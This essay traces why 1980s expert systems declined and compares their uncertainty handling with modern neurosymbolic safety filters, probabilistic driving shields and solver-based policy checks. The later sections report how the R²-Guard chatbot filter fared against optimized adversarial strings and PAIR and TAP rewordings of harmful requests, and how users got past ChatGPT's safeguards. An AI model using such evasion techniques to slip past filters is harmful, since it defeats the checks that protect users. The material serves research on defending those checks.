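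The shell companies then lost money. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. By then, customers could buy a simple shell from Paperback Software for $99. Teknowledge laid off employees, sold its federal division for $1.5 million and merged with American Cimflex, a maker of factory computer systems that was also short of money. The combined company kept losing money for several years.

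The other three lasted longer:

- Carnegie Group had never made an annual profit by 1989. It then recovered under a new president and reported eight profitable quarters by 1992, but in that year it lost its defense business, which was 40 percent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff.
- IntelliCorp earned almost $1 million in 1989 on revenue of $22 million, its last profitable year of the period. In 1990 it began to move away from KEE, and confused customers stopped buying. A sale of the company for $34 million fell through in November 1991.
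- Inference lived on consulting from 1988 to 1990. That work brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit.

The decline was uneven. Artificial Intelligence Corporation, which sold a shell for IBM mainframes, raised $21.4 million from a share offering in June 1990. Its product worked closely with the databases and other programs its customers already had.

Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it in 1989. Texas Instruments stopped making its Lisp machine, the Explorer, in early 1991. Symbolics briefly returned to profit by selling Lisp processors that fitted into Sun and Macintosh computers, but it filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993.

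Japan's Fifth Generation project reached its planned end in 1992 without achieving all its goals, and the takeover of the computer industry that Feigenbaum had warned of never happened. Drew McDermott's worst case had largely come true, though more slowly than he had imagined and with more survivors.

### What carried on

The term "expert system" became less common as the companies declined. Google's count of words in English-language books, cited in Communications of the ACM, shows that mentions of expert systems peaked in the late 1980s, when they were as common as mentions of artificial intelligence, and then fell faster than those of artificial intelligence. By 2010, artificial intelligence appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. These counts don't measure how much people used the technology, and they provide little evidence about other countries. In South Korea, for example,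 AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Researchers avoided the old names in their funding proposals, as Drew McDermott had predicted. Senator mentions "decision support" and "optimization" among the replacements. People in the industry also told Phillips that they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it worked.

Rules stayed in use, mostly inside other software. Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products, so a company could apply rules to its records without buying a separate expert system. NASA wanted to run ART on ordinary computers, but Inference's version needed a Lisp machine, so NASA wrote a similar program called CLIPS. It licensed CLIPS cheaply, and the program was widely used by the late 1990s. Gensym, the former PICON team's company, sold software for managing industrial processes, and in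 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of about $35 million.

Organizations also kept building new systems during the worst years for the vendors. In 1989 AAAI started a yearly conference that accepted only applications already in use. It published 30 papers that year and between 16 and 22 in each of the next seven years. The word "expert" appeared in the titles of eight of the 21 papers in 1991, one of the 17 in 1995, and four of the 18 in 1996.

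The surviving companies that sold expert-system shells found narrower markets. Inference's consultants noticed that customers wanted help with their telephone support centers, and the company went public in 1995 on the strength of a program to provide it. IntelliCorp turned to software for managing company operations, and Teknowledge was profitable again by the end of 1994. Logica, a British computer services firm, bought Carnegie Group in 1998 for $35 million, about half of what the four companies together had raised by 1986.

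## 1990–2026: was the handling of uncertainty to blame?

Few published accounts of the bust put most of the blame on the handling of uncertainty. The most direct is Di Tomaso's magazine column *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty* (2021). Di Tomaso accepts that the perceived failure of expert systems had many causes but writes that "one reason stands out among others", namely a poor understanding of how people reason under uncertainty. Di Tomaso says that most commercial systems adopted MYCIN's certainty factors, which often gave unpredictable and counterintuitive results, and that Pearl's work on probability then rescued the field.

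Heckerman and others had proved that certainty factors could give such results. But Di Tomaso does not name a customer who received bad advice because of them, or a company that failed for that reason. The share of commercial systems that used certainty factors is also unknown.

Pearl's account is more qualified. In *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl (2016) recalled that the rules in rule-based systems "did not combine properly" and that engineers who added new ones had to undo old ones. But he also said that the systems did not succeed for many reasons. One of the main obstacles was that an expert had to spend two or three weeks explaining the job to a programmer. Probability theory would not have removed that obstacle, since Pathfinder's network also took many hours of an expert's time.

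Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, arrived at Stanford in 1982 and heard there that probability was unsuitable for expert systems. Russell (2017) recalled in *Defining Intelligence* that by 1988 he was fairly sure this was wrong and that probability "worked a lot better" than Stanford's rule-based approach to uncertainty. His judgment concerns the methods and leaves open whether customers noticed the difference.

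### Rival explanations

Other writers mention uncertainty as one problem among several, or not at all. Senator lists, without ranking them, five weaknesses that led people to see expert systems as a failed technology. The systems were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn, had difficulty with incomplete or uncertain information, and cost a lot to build and maintain. He adds that many programs dealt with only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for example, so even a program that did it perfectly would not have helped doctors much.

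Communications of the ACM puts more weight on buyers' lack of skills. It compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive prototypes, and became general-purpose products sold by start-ups with university connections. The database companies thrived, but most buyers of expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it. The software was meant to replace scarce experts, but buyers had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The comparison is helpful but does not isolate the effect of skills, because nearly every company has records to store and far fewer have a problem that suits an expert system.

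Phillips blames the vendors' business decisions. Many founders came from universities and had little management experience. They expected to sell software but had to provide consulting, which is less profitable because revenue grows only as fast as the staff. They also sold tools to customers who wanted finished solutions, and programs written in Lisp were hard to connect to a company's databases. Phillips quotes the marketing writer Geoffrey Moore, who in 1991 gave similar reasons for AI's failure to reach ordinary business customers, including the lack of an established design method. Neither he nor Phillips lists uncertain reasoning as a cause. But Phillips studied the companies rather than the quality of their programs' advice, so her research was not designed to detect faults in the programs' reasoning.

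IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives a simpler explanation, that the market crashed because expert systems needed specialized hardware and could not compete with cheaper desktop computers. This fits Symbolics and LMI, but much of the software already ran on ordinary machines. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, estimated that Lisp workstations made up only about a fifth of the hardware used for expert systems. VP-Expert, a cheap shell for personal computers, had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools.

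### Why companies dropped their systems

The most useful evidence comes from Gill (1995), *Early Expert-Systems*, which traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a catalog compiled in 1987. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill's analysis suggested that many systems were short-lived mainly because of managerial problems, not because they missed technical or economic targets. Users did not accept the system, or the company could not keep its developers, struggled to move from development to maintenance, or changed its priorities.

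This is strong evidence against the claim, but it does not disprove it. Users may reject a program because its advice is poor. A project that failed early because its system produced wrong conclusions might also be missing from a catalog of commercial applications. Still, if faulty formulas had been a common cause of failure, many of the abandoned systems should have missed their technical targets.

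A British survey from the boom years suggests the same. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a 1984 report by interviewing staff at 15 companies, including British Petroleum, Unilever and British Coal. They chose companies likely to have interesting experience and left out the banks, so the sample was not representative. Discussing what training courses should cover, they wrote that "uncertainty is only a concern for a minority". Some large projects had failed, mainly because the local managers who supported them had moved to other jobs. Practitioners disagreed about how to treat uncertainty numerically but were very optimistic about the technology.

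Research on what made expert systems succeed also led to mostly managerial advice. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) recommended that companies influence users' expectations, select their experts better and find out how a system would affect its users' jobs. It also advised matching the development tools to the business problem, which could include choosing a suitable way to combine evidence, among many other choices.

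By early 1990, American customers were growing more confident, according to Cutter Information Corp., because "they have found that the technology works". The newsletter counted several hundred medium-sized to large applications in use and several thousand smaller ones. It also estimated US sales of the more expensive tools:

| Type of tool | Sales in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sales in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
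| For personal computers and workstations, mostly $5,000 to $8,000 | 3,500 copies, $23.5 million | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies, $30 million |
| For mainframes | 175 copies, $11 million | 400 copies, $25 million | 237 copies, $22 million |

Combined revenue from the two types rose by about half in a year when several vendors did worse than they had expected. Customers were moving to tools that worked with their mainframes, and the makers of Lisp tools had found that very few companies wanted theirs. The newsletter called its own methods "less than scientific", and its readers managed and developed expert systems, so it had some reason to be optimistic about the industry. Even so, a trade publication that discussed the vendors' failures this openly would probably have mentioned complaints about wrong conclusions if they had been widespread.

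Companies also kept reporting successes. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers dated from 1986 or later. Organizations are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, so the survey cannot show what proportion of systems failed.

DARPA had cut its funding because of disappointing results and a tight budget. Communications of the ACM quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman as writing that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". DARPA's self-driving vehicle had to interpret ambiguous camera images, so uncertainty in a broad sense may have contributed to the disappointing results. But interpreting images is a different problem from combining the numbers attached to an expert's rules.

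### Did the timing fit?

Adams described the main flaws of certainty factors in 1976, four years before DEC began using XCON. The formulas changed little as the market grew and then shrank, so they cannot be the only reason the decline began in 1987.

The flaws could have had a delayed effect. A company that bought a shell in 1984 had to write the rules, use the program and compare its advice with what happened, which might have taken several years. But the first vendors to get into serious trouble were the makers of Lisp machines, whose computers could run any Lisp program, whatever method it used to combine evidence. Cheaper workstations and the loss of government business are simpler explanations for their decline.

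### Did systems without uncertain reasoning do better?

If faulty combining functions caused the bust, programs that did not need them should have lasted longer. XCON fits this prediction. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) describes it as a constraint-driven system that was still in use and widely considered one of the most successful expert systems. But XCON also did unusually valuable work and had a large staff, so its survival is only weak evidence that doing without certainty factors helped.

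IntelliCorp and Inference, two vendors whose main products were not built around certainty factors, lasted longer than Teknowledge, which had commercialized MYCIN's shell. But they also declined. There were too few companies, and too many other differences between them, to say that certainty factors hurt Teknowledge.

Three applications in the British survey show several ways a program could deal with incomplete information. British Telecom's Herald used 270 rules to find faults in the circuit boards of office telephones, and at one repair center it let a non-expert engineer fix them without help. British Gas's CORPS predicted how long the tubing in a gas well would last before it corroded. Engineers often lacked some measurements at the design stage, so the program assumed the worst case for each missing value and gave a cautious estimate of the tubing's life instead of a degree of belief.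 The engineer could run it again for a more accurate figure as more measurements arrived.

British Coal's UFEL did weigh uncertain evidence. It was meant to predict whether work on a new coal face would release far more methane than normal, a problem nobody had solved consistently. The program had about 700 rules. It gave statistical weights to the answers to its questions, combined these weights into one and used further rules to assess the risk. Herald and CORPS, both in regular use, seem not to have needed anything like a certainty factor.

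Poor handling of uncertainty should have done the most harm in diagnosis. In a comment on the recollections at Software Memories, a reader describes working in the mid-1990s for a company whose product found faults in computer networks and competed with rule-based programs. According to the reader, the best of those programs could process only a couple of changes per second, far too few for a real network, and they gave absurd answers when a problem went slightly beyond their rules. These are a competitor's complaints, but they concern speed and narrow knowledge rather than the way the programs weighed evidence.

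### Did better methods revive the market?

Bayesian networks gave engineers a sound alternative by 1988. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, leading researchers adopted probabilistic methods within a few years, but the commercial boom did not return. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Programmers kept automating decisions with rules during the 1990s, but they called this "business logic".

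The market's failure to recover is only weak evidence against the claim, because the new methods arrived after many customers and investors had lost interest. The methods also took time to become products, so a company disappointed by a shell in 1987 could not simply have bought a better one the next year. Intellipath, for example, went on sale in 1988 without its full network.

Probabilistic methods did later succeed commercially in speech recognition. IBM's researchers had trained a program on text, including 100 million words of legal documents, to estimate which word was likely to come next. By the end of the 1990s, products based on this approach could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. The researchers' programs used probabilities and learned them from data instead of relying on rules written by linguists. Expert systems lacked both features, so this success does not show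 which one mattered more, and it does not clearly support Di Tomaso.

### The cost of adding rules

A more plausible version of the claim is that the handling of uncertainty made expert systems harder to maintain. Rules with certainty factors are not modular, because the right number for one rule depends on which other rules the program contains. As the program grows, engineers must spend more time rechecking old rules whenever they add new ones. Eventually the owner decides that the program costs too much to maintain and reports a problem with staff or upkeep, even though the underlying cause is the function that combines certainty factors.

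Suppose two rules support the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.8, and the expert agrees. An engineer then adds a third rule with a strength of 0.5, whose evidence partly overlaps with that of the other two. The formula now gives 0.9 when all three apply, but the expert thinks 0.85 is right. Lowering the new rule's strength to 0.25 corrects this case, but the program then gives 0.25 instead of 0.5 when only the third rule applies. Lowering the strengths of the older rules instead would reduce the 0.8 that the expert had approved.

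Pearl comes closest to making this argument. He said that hundreds of rules interacted in ways the doctor "did not quite understand", and that a change of procedure in a hospital could mean rewriting the whole system. With a Bayesian network for diagnosing car engines, by contrast, an engineer could account for a new fuel pump by changing only the part that modeled it. An analyst's recollections at Software Memories also list the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among three technical reasons for the industry's failure. The other two were that the programs could not use large amounts of data and that their designers assumed the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads.

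XCON is the main evidence against this version. It used no certainty factors, yet it became increasingly hard to modify. DEC's new products accounted for much of the work, but XCON's rules also interfered with one another. The same reader's comment on Software Memories recalls that, while XCON was being moved from research into use at DEC, new rules would send the program into an endless loop, and finding the cause could take hours. According to the comment, the developers eventually added a kind of clock that forced the rules to run in a fixed order.

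This recollection, written decades later, is less favorable than McDermott's 1980 report that the program was easy to change. But the problem the commenter describes is easy to understand, because XCON's rules were instructions for changing a partly finished design, and a new rule could change which one ran next. The rules could affect one another in this way even though the facts were certain.

XCON therefore shows that a large rule-based program could be expensive to maintain without any uncertain reasoning, but certainty factors may still have added to the cost of programs that used them. The extra work would depend on how many rules supported the same conclusion from overlapping evidence. It was probably small in MYCIN, where many conclusions came from a single rule, but programs with more overlap could have been much harder to maintain.

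D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found little sign of a maintenance crisis in Britain. They considered maintaining a set of rules a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than maintaining a large program in COBOL, the standard business language. Most of the systems they saw were small and had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build. Their finding is weak evidence about programs the size of XCON, but such programs were rare.

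### Tasks that companies avoided

Companies may also have avoided jobs that depended heavily on uncertain evidence. Surveys would then record few failures of uncertain reasoning because few companies had tried it. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins report that companies similarly avoided projects where an expert's knowledge was too intangible to put into words, since there were always simpler projects to do. Some professional programmers also told them that the limits of shells "had coloured the choice and depth of applications".

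This possibility weakens the evidence from surveys, including Gill's. It also changes what the claim can explain, because avoiding difficult tasks would keep a market small without making it collapse. The small market could still have contributed to the collapse, since investors had paid for much more growth than simple applications could provide. Gill mentions a forecast of $4 billion for a market that reached about a tenth of that size. If poor methods for handling uncertainty helped keep the market small, they also contributed to investors' disappointment.

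How much they contributed is doubtful. The British companies avoided some tasks because experts could not explain what they knew, and a Bayesian network needs that knowledge too. British Coal attempted a problem that involved uncertainty anyway. Medicine offered many more such problems, but MYCIN had shown that good advice alone did not create a market there.

No study seems to have compared how long systems with and without certainty factors survived when they did similar work. Such a study could start with the systems Gill traced. Researchers could use maintenance records to count how often engineers had to change the strengths of old rules after adding a new one, and records of real cases to count how often a badly combined number led to a wrong decision. In 1985 Heckerman proposed a way to measure the second effect, but it would not show whether customers noticed. Some of the evidence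 may never have been available to outsiders. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that companies became more secretive about a project as it came closer to giving them a competitive advantage.

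## 2018–2026: safety filters that join neural networks to rules

MYCIN relied on a doctor to look at the microscope slide and type in what was there. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network, which is a program that learns from examples, does this instead. It converts an image or text into probabilities for a few named concepts, and explicit rules turn the concepts into an answer. Several research groups have built safety filters this way to check a chatbot's messages or a simulated vehicle's next move. Many of these filters must combine uncertain findings, so their designers face much the same choice as MYCIN's team did about how to combine them.

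### How a neurosymbolic system computes an answer

A common test shows the system two handwritten digits and asks for their sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and the second image 0.4 and 0.6. Two combinations add up to 8: a 3 followed by a 5, and a 5 followed by a 3. The program multiplies the probabilities within each combination and adds the results:

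0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The sums 6 and 10 have the remaining probabilities, 0.28 and 0.18. The training data includes only the correct sum for each pair of images, so nobody has to label the individual digits. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the correct sum more probable.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that works like this and described it as the first to combine general-purpose neural networks fully with probabilistic logic. The network supplies the probabilities of some facts in a logic program, and examples of correct answers are enough to train it.

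Multiplying the two digits' probabilities assumes that the digits are conditionally independent given the images. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, this assumption lets the network produce 20 probabilities instead of one for each of about a million combinations. Idiot Bayes needed fewer probabilities for a similar reason. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), reports that most probabilistic systems of this kind, including DeepProbLog, make the assumption.

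A filter that treats its detectors as independent combines their probabilities with the formula MYCIN used, x + y − xy. Suppose the filter treats a message as unsafe if it contains a threat or encourages violence, and the network gives each a probability of 0.6. The filter then calculates 0.84. But both detectors may be reacting to the word "shoot" in a message that could be about photography. In that case they are right or wrong together, and the probability should stay at 0.6. If the filter blocks anything above 0.8, it will block this message by mistake. A rule that required both concepts would err in the other direction, multiplying the probabilities to get 0.36 instead of 0.6.

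*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurosymbolic systems do not have to assume that concepts are independent. In DeepProbLog, for example, a designer can add a shared cause, such as "the message is about guns", and make both concepts depend on it. Charniak proposed the same remedy in 1983. However, the standard test problems have fixed rules that leave out such causes.

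### Overconfidence from training

The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues showed that the assumption can also distort what a network learns. In their example, a network looks at a traffic light and estimates the probability that the red light is on and the probability that the green light is on. A rule says that both cannot be on at once. Under independence, the probability that the rule holds is

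1 − P(red) × P(green).

Training pushes this toward 1, which is possible only if one of the two probabilities falls to 0. The network therefore becomes certain that one particular light is off, although the rule gives no reason to prefer either. It also cannot express even odds between "only red" and "only green", because two independent probabilities of 0.5 give "both on" a probability of 0.25. The researchers proved that a similar bias affects rules in general. A network that gives a separate probability to every combination can avoid this bias, but in their experiment such networks still tended to favor one combination.

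In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) attributed the bias to the training method instead. The 2024 analysis had used only cases that satisfy the rule, whereas the standard method also includes cases that violate it. They repeated the traffic-light problem with handwritten digits, using a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off, and included pairs of 1s labeled as violations. The network with independent outputs did not develop the bias, but a network with one output for each combination did, and it usually settled on a single permitted combination whatever the images showed.

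Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025). Only a pair of 1s breaks the traffic-light rule, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from any violation and then work out the 0s. Many problems have no such revealing cases. The researchers chose one in which the system sees two digits, each a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will answer every question correctly.

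They trained a network with independent outputs 20 times. It learned to answer the question in every run, but in 11 of them it mistook each digit for the other. The training data contained nothing to indicate which reading was right, so ideally the network would have given each digit a probability of 0.5. But with independent outputs, those probabilities give "the digits differ" a probability of only 0.5, even when the correct answer is obvious. The network therefore has to choose one reading to answer the question.

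The researchers then tried two networks that could represent dependence, and trained them to assign equal probability to all the combinations that fit the answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a network's confidence about the digits and how often it was right.

| Network | Answers correct | Digits correct | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
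| Independent outputs, usual training | 99.8% | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| One output per combination, even-odds training | 99.7% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Second digit predicted from the first, even-odds training | 99.9% | 51.0% | 10.2 |

The new networks identified the digits little better than the old one, but their confidence now reflected that. On the traffic-light problem, where there is nothing to be unsure about, the network with independent outputs got 99.9 percent of the digits right, while the two alternatives got 75.7 and 88.8 percent. Both sides were therefore partly right, because independent outputs did no harm on the problem Faronius and Dos Martires chose but hid real uncertainty on the other.

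### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers call the swapped digits a reasoning shortcut because the system follows its rules and gives correct answers even though its concepts have the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse those concepts in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

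MYCIN did not have this problem because a doctor entered terms such as "Gram-positive" with their usual medical meaning. When a network learns its concepts only from final answers, nothing ties them to their ordinary meanings. Its rules will look correct to anyone who inspects them, and the usual accuracy tests will also miss the fault. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) notes that shortcuts "undermine the safety story" that motivates such systems.

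Rules can be checked for shortcuts in advance, but the check can be slow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case, as with exact inference in Bayesian networks. Many practical sets of rules may still be easy to check.

The most reliable remedy is to have people label the concepts in some of the training data, for example by marking which images contain pedestrians, but this is expensive. Other methods try to lower the network's confidence in concepts it cannot determine. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, 2024) combines several networks trained to differ from one another. If one network classifies an image as a pedestrian and another as a red light, the combined system gives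 a low confidence, and people can label those images first. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) predicts the concepts in stages, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. It assumes independence only within each stage, which keeps the calculation manageable. The soft-ontology method keeps the outputs independent but adds background knowledge about the concepts during training.

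### R²-Guard and harmful messages

Kang and Li (2024) built R²-Guard, a filter for messages to and from chatbots. They objected that existing filters score categories such as "self-harm" and "instructions for self-harm" separately, although any message in the second category also belongs to the first. R²-Guard takes its scores from three existing detectors and adds weighted rules. Some rules connect one category to another, and others connect a category to the verdict "unsafe".

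The program considers every combination of true and false values for the categories and the verdict. It gives each combination the value

(product of the detectors' probabilities) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

The probability that the message is unsafe is the total for the combinations in which it is unsafe, divided by the total for all combinations. Suppose one category has a score of 0.6, the detectors give "unsafe" a score of 0.5, and the rule that the category implies "unsafe" has a weight of 2. The only combination that breaks the rule has the category true and the message safe, and its value is 0.3. The program multiplies the values of the other three by e², or about 7.4. The unsafe combinations then total 3.7 and the safe ones 1.8, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

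The product in this formula still treats the detectors' scores as independent, and the rules only partly correct for that. If very strong rules force the two categories with scores of 0.6 to be true or false together, the program compares 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "both" with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "neither" and gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. This is much closer to 0.6 than the earlier 0.84, but the program still counts the shared cue twice.

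Weights learned from real messages might compensate for such errors. Kang and Li also propose setting the weights without real messages, by generating random category scores and discarding those that contradict the rules. This performed about as well as learning from real data on the two data sets where they compared the methods. But random scores contain no information about how often actual detectors make the same mistake.

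The fairest comparison is with a filter that simply takes the highest score from the same detectors:

| Test | Highest score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Separating safe from unsafe messages, average of six data sets (1 is perfect) | 0.816 | 0.869 |
| Harmful requests detected, no disguise | 88.3% | 100% |
| The same requests with a string of characters optimized against a copy of R²-Guard | 65.6% | 97.3% |
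| The same requests reworded by a language model, PAIR method | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| The same requests reworded by a language model, TAP method | 27.8% | 37.5% |

The first row is good evidence that the rules help, because those data sets contain safe messages as well as harmful ones. The measure (the area under the precision-recall curve) depends only on how a filter ranks the messages, so a formula that exaggerated every score in the same way would not reduce the area.

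The other rows come from a set of requests that are all harmful. A filter that flagged every message would catch 100 percent of them, so a formula that pushes scores upward has an advantage, even if the higher scores aren't justified. R²-Guard's lead also nearly disappears against PAIR. Kang and Li suggest that rewording had made some requests less harmful, for example by turning "grab the gun" into "grab the water gun". None of these tests varied the independence assumption while keeping the rules the same, so how much the assumption reduces accuracy is still unknown, as it was for MYCIN after the rounding experiment.

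### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A shield checks the agent's actions against safety rules as it learns. Early shields had to classify each action as either safe or unsafe, and rejected the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) replaced this classification with a probability that the action is safe.

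In their driving example, a network estimates a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and under one rule, accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent was equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is always safe, the values before rescaling are 0.14 for accelerating and 0.5 for braking. The agent now accelerates 22 percent of the time instead of 50, and the chance of a crash falls from 36 to 16 percent. Some risk remains because this kind of shield makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't forbid them.

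The shield's program treats the facts from the sensors as independent. Suppose the network reports that the lanes to the left and right are clear, and each report has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. The program calculates a 0.01 chance that both are wrong, but if one smear on the camera could hide both obstacles, the true figure could be as high as 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simple games, training each agent for 600,000 steps. With noisy sensors, the shielded agent broke the safety rules 51 percent less often than an agent without a shield and 25 percent less often than one whose shield rejected actions outright. It also earned slightly more reward than either. But the noisy sensors were still more than 99 percent accurate, and the reductions were almost the same with perfect sensors, so the games were a weak test of how well the method works when sensors fail together.

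Their shield normally looks only one step ahead. In one of the games, looking three steps ahead reduced violations by about 30 percent. A four-step version needed 40 sensor readings instead of 4, and each evaluation took 27 seconds instead of 0.01 seconds.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, found a way to look further ahead with less computation. Their shield evaluates whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection, and learns from experience how safe each one is. After every step, it multiplies the safety of that step by its current safety estimate for the rest of the maneuver, then moves its estimate for the whole maneuver toward that product.

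They tested the new shield on a small simulated street map where, 30 percent of the time, the vehicle repeated its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen. Compared with the one-step shield, the new shield reduced violations by 98 percent when it had learned its estimates beforehand and by 75 percent when it learned them alongside the agent. On a larger map with a long detour, the agent learned to reach its destination with the new shield but not with the one-step shield.

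Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that they are conditionally independent given the route. If ten steps are each 99 percent safe, the maneuver comes out as about 90 percent safe. But if a single sensor fault would make all ten unsafe at once, the correct figure is 99 percent. In that case the assumption makes the shield too cautious, especially about long maneuvers. The experiments could not show this effect because Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Each step was therefore either safe or unsafe, and the only uncertainty was where the vehicle would go.

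### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Companies that use chatbots for customer service want the answers to agree with their written policies. In one approach, a language model translates the policy into logical rules and the chatbot's answer into facts. A solver, a program that finds contradictions in logical formulas, then checks the facts against the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical implementation of this idea.

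Suppose a shop accepts returns less than 30 days after purchase, and its chatbot tells a customer that an item bought 45 days ago can be returned. The system translates the rule into "if a return is allowed, days < 30" and the chatbot's answer into "a return is allowed" and "days = 45". A solver finds that these contradict each other, so the system can block or correct the answer. Like XCON, the solver uses no probabilities, so it makes no independence assumptions.

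The uncertainty is in the translation, which the language model now does instead of a knowledge engineer. If it writes "days > 30" by mistake, the solver will approve the wrong answer without making any logical error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls the translation "an independent point of failure" and shows that a formula with a reversed inequality can get the same verdict as the correct one. It addresses this with another model trained to judge whether a formula matches the original text.

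*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) translates the policy and the customer's question in separate steps. A language model first turns the policy into rules and a list of the facts they require. When a customer asks a question, the model that extracts those facts sees the list but not the full policy. The researchers tested whether the verdict stayed the same when they reworded each question in six ways, including adding misleading context and using a frustrated tone.

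Another check translates the rules back into ordinary language. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the system first divides the policy into numbered requirements and confirms that each has at least one rule. A model that has not seen the policy then describes each rule in words, and the system compares the description with the original requirement. This comparison should catch a reversed inequality. It is less useful if the models share a misunderstanding, because their agreement is then weak evidence that the rule is correct.

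It can also miss an ambiguity in the policy. If the shop meant 30 business days, the rule "fewer than 30 days after purchase" would match the written requirement but turn away customers who were entitled to a return. Someone who knows what the shop intended has to read the rules. *LeanGuard* (2026), which checks the actions of AI agents, starts from a policy that has already passed such a review. Its guarantees hold only relative to that formal policy and to the inputs the system trusts.

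## 2024–2026: proposals for AI with quantified safety guarantees

A solver can show that a chatbot's answer agrees with a shop's formal returns policy, but to show that an AI system's next action will be harmless, it would also need a description of how people, machines and nature respond. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed adding a mathematical description of those responses so that developers could prove a system is safe, or at least calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argued that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

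### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The design has three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It produces either a proof of compliance or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Both are only as reliable as the world model.

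For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked list of rules about lawful driving and avoiding injury. The world model would cover the car's parts, other road users and the weather. During each trip, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a backup system with a shorter list of rules would take over.

The probabilities in a world model can come from several sources. Engineers can write the model by hand, as they already do for some aircraft controllers. A language model can write the world model as a program for people to check, or a neural network can learn many competing world models from data. The most ambitious option is to derive the world model from the laws of physics.

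Only some versions of the design are neurosymbolic. The AI under test can be of any kind, and a hand-written model with a formal proof needs no neural network. But one type of specification combines logical rules with a neural network that determines whether a term such as "pedestrian" applies. That version is fully neurosymbolic, and reasoning shortcuts could affect it.

### Valid proofs from wrong probabilities

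A probability can change depending on what else is known, unlike the validity of a step in a proof. Heckerman and Horvitz showed this for the rules of expert systems. A verifier's reasoning can therefore be valid even when the evidence it starts from was combined incorrectly.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard calculation from safety engineering. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times would then both miss it once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from fog that blinds both, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, 100 times as often. Each step of the proof is still valid, but its premise that the failures are independent is false.

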